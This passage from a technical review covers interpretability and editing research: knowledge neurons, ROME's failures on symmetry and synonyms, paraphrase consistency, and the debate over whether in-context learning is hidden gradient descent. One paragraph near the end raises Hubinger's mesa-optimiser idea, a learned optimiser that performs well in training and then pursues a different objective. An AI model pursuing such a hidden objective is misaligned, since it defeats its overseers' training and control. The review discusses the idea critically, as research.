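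The plural neuron doesn't quite follow the grammatical rule, either. Zeroing it also made "scattered" less likely, although that word can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". "Scattered" appears more often with plural nouns, and Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together.

They then tested ROME with two new criteria. Symmetry requires that a model edited to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". Synonymy requires that an edit still hold when a term is replaced with a synonym. After an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". ROME carried out between 96% and 100% of the requested edits in these datasets, but its symmetry and synonymy scores were much lower. The synonymy failures are more damaging, because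 Meng and colleagues had already said that ROME's edits work in only one direction, and a model that completes "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy" is still correct.

This is why Niu and colleagues say that feed-forward modules store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. Someone who knows that dentists treat toothaches also knows that they treat tooth pain, because the phrases mean the same thing, but ROME's edits are tied to particular words. The neurons that Dai and colleagues' method finds somewhat influence which word the model produces, but the rest of the network mostly determines it.

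Finding grammar neurons doesn't by itself refute fact neurons, since a model could easily have both. The method looks for neurons that raise the probability of a particular word at the blank, and it should find some whether the word is "Dublin" or "those". It's also less surprising for a network to have a neuron for plurals, which matter in a large share of all sentences, than one for the capital of Ireland. But the experiment does remove an argument for the thesis, because a short list of influential neurons can no longer count as a sign of stored knowledge. The case against the thesis has to rest on how those neurons behave, and their small effects and sensitivity to wording do count against it.

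### When the wording changes, so do the neurons

If a few neurons hold a fact, different ways of asking about it should lead to the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. They searched for neurons separately for each paraphrase of a question and computed a consistency score for each fact:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\text{neurons found for more than one paraphrase}}{\text{neurons found for any paraphrase}} .$$

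They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold. So that the result wouldn't depend on one search method, they used three, including Dai and colleagues'. All three classified 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b.

These percentages depend on the threshold, and a second way of setting it gave 53%, 70% and 70%. The scores themselves are more informative. By Dai and colleagues' method, the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b scored 0.03 on average, and even the "consistent" ones scored only 0.16, which means that about five-sixths of the neurons found for a typical consistent fact turned up for just one wording.

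The original paper could easily have missed this, because adjusting the paraphrase filter until only a few neurons remain can produce a short list even when the neurons for different paraphrases overlap little.

A noisy search would also produce low consistency, so Chen and colleagues checked by erasing facts. In GPT-2, they zeroed the weights of the neurons found for one wording of a fact. For inconsistent facts, erasure scored 0.50 on that wording but only 0.09 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.55 and 0.47. The neurons evidently mattered to the wording they were found for, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Zeroing the neurons for every wording at once raised the score on other wordings to 0.60 but also tripled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

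Chen and colleagues propose that knowledge neurons are tied to a question rather than to a fact, and that attention selects which of them to use. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores for a question, that question's knowledge neurons became much less active and the right answer became less likely, while other neurons changed little. This selectivity is more interesting than the effect itself, since attention would be expected to have some effect here.

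As a fix, they propose editing the neurons whose scores are high on average and vary little between paraphrases. In LLaMA3-8b, this raised the erasure score on other wordings of inconsistent facts from 0.04 to 0.30, but perplexity rose 9%. The method resembles Dai and colleagues' paraphrase filter, and its partial success suggests that some facts do have a small set of neurons shared across wordings.

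### Three results from 2026

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports the least favourable result so far for the idea that knowledge neurons store facts. Balogh studied the last feed-forward module of GPT-2 Small and took the 20 neurons with the highest attribution for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each appeared in the lists for 16 to 19 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Zeroing a prompt's 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer for 17 prompts, and the average change over all 20 was a rise of 8 percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", and that the fact arrives through attention.

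Unlike the original test, this one covers only one layer, and Balogh mentions no paraphrase filter. The filter might not have helped, because a neuron that responds to nearly every prompt will also respond to every paraphrase of one prompt. In BERT, however, facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, so the two models seem to differ in this respect.

The rise in probability is also odd, because the formula for a neuron scaled alone implies that switching off a neuron with a high positive score lowers the answer's probability. Either the 20 neurons interact strongly, or the ranking included neurons with large negative scores, which Dai and colleagues' method would discard. Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts.

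In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report a much more favourable result for single neurons. They looked for neurons that represent an entity, such as Barack Obama, rather than a fact about it. For each of 200 well-known entities, they ran prompts about different attributes and picked the neuron whose activation at the end of the name was strongest and steadiest. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these "entity cells" were in the first six of 28 layers.

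Multiplying the Obama cell's activation by −3 cut a normalised measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. This multiplication is a harsher intervention than switching a neuron off, because it reverses the neuron's contribution. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test of this kind.

The reverse experiment is more impressive. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average representation of an entity, and activated a single cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five guesses 63.3% of the time. When they activated another entity's cell instead, the figure was 1.8%. They chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, which somewhat inflates the result. The same cell also turned up for most misspellings and variants of Obama's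 name. But the causal evidence was weaker in the other six models they tried, so these findings may be partly peculiar to Qwen2.5-7B.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied whole layers. For 2,000 facts in each of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they looked for a smallest set of layers that must process the subject's name for the model to answer correctly. For a question about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they fed values from the same question about Bill Gates into the layers outside the set. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name.

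The sets contained several layers, and 33.1% of the sets in LLaMA and 78.6% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, it found another set that worked for 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. This fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that several layers could supply the same fact. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may never use the second set unless someone interferes with the first.

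These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments look at different points in the process. An early neuron could help to identify Obama, several layers could then retrieve what the model knows about him, and the last layers could adjust which word comes out. Disabling the early neuron would then disrupt all the later retrieval. Dai and colleagues' neurons, which were measured at the blank and are mostly in BERT's top layers, would belong to the final stage, where "token expression patterns" is a fair description. This is only a plausible guess, because nobody has shown all these stages in one model.

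### What later work took from the method

ROME owes less to knowledge neurons than Niu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues suggest when they describe it as inspired by them. Meng and colleagues cite Dai and colleagues' paper and compare their method with it, but they took the mathematics of their edit from research on associative memories and on rewriting image models. Dai and colleagues' main contribution to editing was probably to show early on that directly changing a few feed-forward weights could change a fact.

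Researchers have kept using the method for finding knowledge neurons for longer than the method for editing them. Besides grammar, they have applied it to multilingual models, where, according to Chen and colleagues, some knowledge neurons work across languages and others in only one. Work on neuron-level editing also continues. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) studies how to make many edits one after another. In its tests of sequential edits on ZsRE, an older editing method, MEND, scored zero in GPT-2 XL, where Meng and colleagues had measured 75.9% for single edits.

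Whether an edited model has learned anything is still an open question. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) investigates "surface compliance", in which a model appears to accept an edit without learning it. Its experiments only cover models of up to 8 billion parameters, partly because RLEdit, a recent method, needs almost 80 gigabytes of graphics memory to edit a model of that size.

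## Is learning from examples in a prompt a hidden form of gradient descent?

The group's third paper is about how a model picks up a new task, rather than what it stores. A prompt might contain several film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", then one without a label. A large language model will usually supply the right label, although its weights never change. In December 2022 Dai and colleagues proposed that the model is in effect finetuning itself, because its attention modules compute something equivalent to a weight update as it reads the examples. They described models as doing this "Secretly" in the paper's ACL title and "Implicitly" in the title of a later version.

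### Attention rewritten as a weight update

The argument starts from an identity about ordinary training, which Dai and colleagues credit to Aizerman and colleagues (1964) and Irie and colleagues (2022). Take a layer that multiplies its input *x* by a grid of weights $W_0$. Each step of gradient descent on a training input $x_i$ adds $e_i x_i^{T}$ to the grid, where $e_i$ is an error signal: the direction in which the output should move, scaled by the size of the step. After training, the layer computes

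$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^{T}\Big)x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

The sum on the right looks like attention because it weights each training input's error signal in proportion to how well that input matches the new one.

Dai and colleagues run this identity backwards. An attention head computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for each token in the prompt, and a query *q* for the token it is working on. (These keys and values come from the prompt, unlike the fixed ones in a feed-forward module.) Dai and colleagues drop the softmax and a scaling factor, so the output is just the sum of $v_i(k_i \cdot q)$ over all tokens. Some of those tokens belong to the new question and the rest to the examples, so the sum splits in two:

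$$\sum_{\text{question}} v_j\,(k_j \cdot q) + \sum_{\text{examples}} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_{\text{question}} v_j k_j^{T} + \sum_{\text{examples}} v_i k_i^{T}\Big)q = (W_{\mathrm{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}})\,q .$$

$W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ is the matrix the head would use with no examples (ZSL stands for zero-shot learning). The examples add $\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}$, which has the same form as a series of gradient steps, but with attention values in place of the error signals. Dai and colleagues call these values "meta-gradients".

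Suppose an example token has the value (2, 0) and the key (1, 1), and the query is (1, 0). As attention, the key and query multiply to 1, so the token contributes 1 × (2, 0) = (2, 0). As a weight update,

$$v k^{T} q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two always agree because the derivation only regroups a product, which is also why it proves rather little. In real training, $e_i$ points towards a smaller error, but in attention, $v_i$ is whatever the head computes from the token, and nothing in the algebra makes it reduce any error. The derivation works equally well for a network with random weights or a prompt that contains no task. The head builds $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$, the matrix being updated, from the words of the question, so it isn't part of the model's weights and lasts only for that prompt.

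The missing softmax also matters because it makes a real head's attention weights sum to one, so more attention to the examples means less to the question's own tokens. In the simplified version, the examples add to the output without reducing the contribution of the question's tokens. Dai and colleagues concede that standard attention may be more complex, and they rely on experiments to connect it to their simplified analysis.

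### Comparing in-context learning with finetuning

The experiments used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six classification tasks. Each model either read up to 32 examples in its prompt or was trained on the same examples. To match in-context learning as closely as possible, the training took one step per example, in the same order, and changed only the weights that produce keys and values.

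Their first measure is the share of questions that the model got right with in-context learning, out of those it got wrong with no examples and right after finetuning. The averages were 85.56% for the smaller model and 89.39% for the larger one. The table shows the smaller model's results, in percent.

| Task | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, finetuned | Accuracy, in-context | Share of finetuning's corrections also made in context |
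|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews, 2 labels) | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 91.84 |
| SST5 (film reviews, 5 labels) | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 66.67 |
| MR (film reviews, 2 labels) | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 | 97.08 |
| Subj (opinion or fact) | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 87.17 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 | 83.08 |
| CB (entailment) | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 87.50 |

The last two columns should be read together, though Dai and colleagues do not compare them. On SST2, in-context learning was right on 92.7% of all questions, so it would get about 92% of almost any set of questions right, including the ones that finetuning corrected. The recall of 91.84% is therefore little evidence that the two methods fix the same answers. The same is true for Subj and AGNews. This comparison is rough, because recall should be compared with accuracy on the questions that the model first got wrong, which are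 probably harder, and the paper doesn't report that accuracy. On SST5 and CB, recall is well above accuracy, so the two methods seem to agree on which answers to fix. But CB has only 56 test questions, and two methods that both pushed the model towards a label it had underused would also agree in this way.

The accuracies are some evidence against the theory. Averaged over the six tasks, finetuning raised accuracy from about 55% to 64%, and in-context learning raised it to about 75%. If reading the examples were the same as this kind of training, it shouldn't work so much better.

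The other measures compare what happens inside the models. Dai and colleagues computed how in-context learning and finetuning each changed the attention modules' outputs, then took the cosine between the two changes, which is 1 if they have the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.186 in the smaller model and 0.225 in the larger, against about 0 for random changes. Finetuning also made the model's attention to words in the question more similar to its attention during in-context learning. That similarity rose from 0.338 to 0.442 in the smaller model and from 0.355 to 0.434 in the larger.

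A third comparison ranks the example tokens by how much attention they receive. A finetuned model has no examples in its prompt, so Dai and colleagues instead scored each training token by how closely its query matched the current query. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.193 in the smaller model and 0.214 in the larger. This score contains no error signal, so the correlation may only mean that heads attend to similar tokens.

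Finally, they tried to use the theory to improve the transformer. Momentum is a standard addition to gradient descent in which each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. Treating values as gradients, they added a fading sum of recent values to each head's output:

$$\mathrm{MoAttn}(q_t) = \mathrm{Attn}(q_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\eta^{\,t-i}\,v_i , \qquad 0 < \eta < 1 .$$

Dai and colleagues trained two models of 350 million parameters, one with this change and one without. Average accuracy on six in-context tasks was 54.7% with the change and 51.9% without it. However, the extra term also makes the model favour recent tokens, which helped in earlier work that they cite, so the gain would not be surprising even if the theory were wrong.

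### Models that have learned nothing score about as well

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the internal comparisons on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found two problems with the 0.186 figure.

One is in the measure. Dai and colleagues scaled every output to length 1 before computing the changes. Let *z* be the output with no examples, with length 1, and suppose that the two methods add completely unrelated random vectors *r* and *r′*, each with squared length 3 and at right angles to *z* and to each other. The new outputs, *z* + *r* and *z* + *r′*, both have length 2. After scaling, the first change is (*z* + *r*)/2 − *z* = (*r* − *z*)/2, and the second is (*r′* − *z*)/2. Both now contain −*z*/2, so

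$$\cos = \frac{(r-z)\cdot(r'-z)}{\lVert r-z\rVert\,\lVert r'-z\rVert} = \frac{1}{2 \times 2} = \frac14 .$$

Without the scaling, the cosine would be 0. The random baseline in the original paper didn't reveal the scaling's effect because its changes were drawn at random and had no shared part. When Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The other problem is the baseline, because a model with random weights cannot learn in context, and any similarity it shows must therefore come from the architecture or the measure. Deutch and colleagues tested such a model, and another that kept only its trained embeddings and normalisation layers. They also corrected the attention measure to compare changes in attention instead of the attention itself, most of which stays the same. The scores here are averages over the five tasks for which they report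 every score.

| | Similarity of changes in attention outputs | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| No training | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The trained model does no better than an untrained one on attention outputs, which removes most of the support that Dai and colleagues drew from this measure. Deutch and colleagues slightly overstate the case in saying that untrained models score at least as well in general, because the trained model scores higher on attention weights, though not on every task.

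They also point out that information flows differently in the two processes. Finetuning works backwards from the error at the model's output, so the update to layer 5 depends on layers 6, 7 and so on. When a model reads a prompt, layer 5 receives information only from the layers below it. Training could perhaps teach a layer to produce what later layers will use, but the layer has no access to the gradients that finetuning would use.

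So Deutch and colleagues built a version of gradient descent without this difference. It converts each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, as if that layer were the model's last, and updates only that layer to reduce the error. Averaged over all six tasks, this raised the similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167, and of changes in attention weights from 0.267 to 0.336. Both scores are still low. They warn that the increase may have an irrelevant cause, such as their version's larger updates. They also note that their measures assume every layer performs gradient descent on itself, so they could miss a looser resemblance.

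### Does the order of the examples settle it?

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) distinguish two easily confused hypotheses. Under the stronger one, in-context learning in any transformer trained on ordinary text is equivalent to gradient descent on any well-defined task. Under the weaker one, for a given task, there is some set of transformer weights for which the two are equivalent. Evidence that a transformer *can* do gradient descent supports only the weaker hypothesis, and they read Dai and colleagues as claiming the stronger.

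Their main argument is that in-context learning can't be equivalent to gradient descent because only one of them depends on the order of the examples. Gradient descent averages the error over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference, while in-context learning is known to be very sensitive to order.

This argument fails against Dai and colleagues because their finetuning took one step per example, in the order of the prompt, so order can matter. Deutch and colleagues make the same point. Shen and colleagues do consider one-at-a-time updates, though in connection with a different paper. They gave LLaMA-7B eight news examples in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied significantly more under in-context learning than under two forms of training that process examples in sequence.

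Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the examples, measuring every 20, whereas Dai and colleagues used a single pass. Shen and colleagues found that the order of the examples mattered less as training went on, so a model trained for a single pass might have been more sensitive to order than any they measured. Their experiment makes it less likely that learning from examples in a prompt is equivalent to gradient descent, but doesn't rule it out.

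They also compared the outputs of in-context learning and finetuning directly, giving LLaMA-7B one to eight examples of four tasks. They measured accuracy and how much the model's ten most probable next tokens overlapped between the two methods. In-context learning was usually more accurate and improved faster with more examples. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed its top tokens less than switching to finetuning did. Finetuning needed far more data. On news topics, it reached 42% accuracy with 8 examples and 69% with 512.

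This is good evidence that in-context learning differs from finetuning a model until it converges. It's weaker evidence against Dai and colleagues' version, because a model finetuned for 200 passes over eight examples will overfit, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. The overlap test is also very strict. When they compared finetuned models with each other, at different learning rates and stages of training, most pairs had little overlap too.

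### Small models that do learn by gradient descent

The weaker hypothesis has much better support. In the same month as Dai and colleagues' paper, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied regression, where each example is a list of numbers $x_i$ with an answer $y_i$, and the task is to find weights *W* that make $Wx_i$ close to $y_i$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate η and *N* examples, changes *W* by

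$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^{T}.$$

They found weights for a single attention layer without softmax that reproduce this step exactly. The layer's keys supply the $x_i$, and its values supply the actual errors $Wx_i - y_i$, which are missing from Dai and colleagues' derivation, so the update here does reduce an error.

They then trained such a layer from scratch on a stream of random regression problems, mostly with ten examples each. The trained layer performed as well as one step of gradient descent and made almost identical predictions. Its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand, apart from rescalings that leave the output unchanged. Deeper models learned a better method than plain gradient descent, because they also transformed the inputs between steps.

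Shen and colleagues object that the hand-built key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, while LLaMA's real matrices are far less sparse. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match, and two matrices of non-zero numbers can have a product that is mostly zeros. A more serious limitation is that these models were trained on exactly the kind of problem they later solved, which isn't how GPT acquired its ability to learn in context.

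Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained models only to predict the next item in artificial sequences, and again found gradient-based learning, now spread over several layers. The early layers combined neighbouring items into one token, which supplied the input-answer pairs that the later layers needed. In *Softmax > Linear* (2025), Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh put the softmax back and used classification instead of regression. Their one-layer models learned a variant of gradient descent that gives more weight to examples close to the question. All of these results still come from small models on synthetic data.

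Alignment researchers were interested because of what Evan Hubinger and colleagues had in 2019 called a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself runs an optimisation process. Such a network has its own objective, which training shapes only indirectly, so it could do well in training and then competently pursue something else in new circumstances. Until these papers, there was little evidence that ordinary training produces learned optimisers. Von Oswald and colleagues used Hubinger's term for what they found.

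The result gives little reason to infer danger, because the learned objective is a squared error on the numbers in the prompt, which is very different from a goal about the world. It's also unclear whether the result applies to large language models. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, asks what loss GPT would be minimising, how it would compute that loss from a plain-language prompt, and whether it would do so for every prompt. It also objects that von Oswald and colleagues studied small models on toy problems, not GPT. Von Oswald had made a similar point in a comment on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a summary on the same forum. He wrote that the claim covered only the simple problems studied and that he was looking for a way to test it in pretrained models.

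### An exact update for any prompt

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, return to Dai and colleagues' idea that a prompt acts like a weight update, but without dropping the softmax. They put the update in the feed-forward module that follows attention. Let *W* be that module's first grid of weights, *a* the attention output for the current token without the examples, and $a_C$ the output with them. (This is the simplest case, which leaves out the connections that carry a token past each module.) They define

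$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}} .$$

Multiplying out gives $(W + \Delta W)a = Wa + W(a_C - a) = Wa_C$, so the module with changed weights and no examples produces exactly the same output as the original module with the examples. The update has rank 1 (it is a single column of numbers times a single row) and is the smallest change that produces this match.

The formula is the same as ROME's rank-one edit without the matrix *C*, although ROME changes the module's second weight matrix. Dherin and colleagues suggest that fact editing may therefore intervene on the mechanism that models use to adapt to a prompt. But the smallest change that makes a matrix map one given input to one given output always has this form, so the resemblance is probably due more to linear algebra than to how transformers work.

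The theorem is also too general to explain in-context learning. It holds for any prompt, for untrained weights, and for older recurrent networks in place of attention. Dherin and colleagues show that the updates from adding one token at a time have the form of gradient descent, and then explain in a frank remark why this is unsurprising. Given any sequence of changes $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$, one can define the loss at step *i* as

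$$L_i(W) = -\tfrac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{trace}(G_i^{T}W),$$

and $G_i$ is then a gradient step on that loss with learning rate *h*. The loss comes from the step and not the other way round. They argue that the interesting part is what each step contains, namely the effect of one more token on the attention output. In a transformer trained on regression, the updates did reduce the error much as finetuning did, and pointed in similar directions. That is more informative than the theorem, but it is another small model on the problem it was trained for.

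Two papers extend the algebra to more realistic models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers every token position, later layers and a standard form of normalisation. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) covers the designs behind Gemma, Llama, Mistral and others. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues asked Gemma 3 to write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and changed the weights instead. With 32-bit arithmetic, the model chose the same tokens throughout. With 16-bit arithmetic, 87.5% of the tokens matched, and a more stable version of the update raised this to 100%.

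Goldwaser and colleagues state that such an equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm. They also had to recompute the update for every token the model wrote, because it depends on the token being processed as well as on the prompt. Finetuning, by contrast, produces one set of weights for every later question. Dai and colleagues' simplified attention does the same, since its $\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ doesn't depend on the query. Dherin and colleagues could only approximate a fixed update, by averaging over up to 100 questions in a one-layer model trained on regression.
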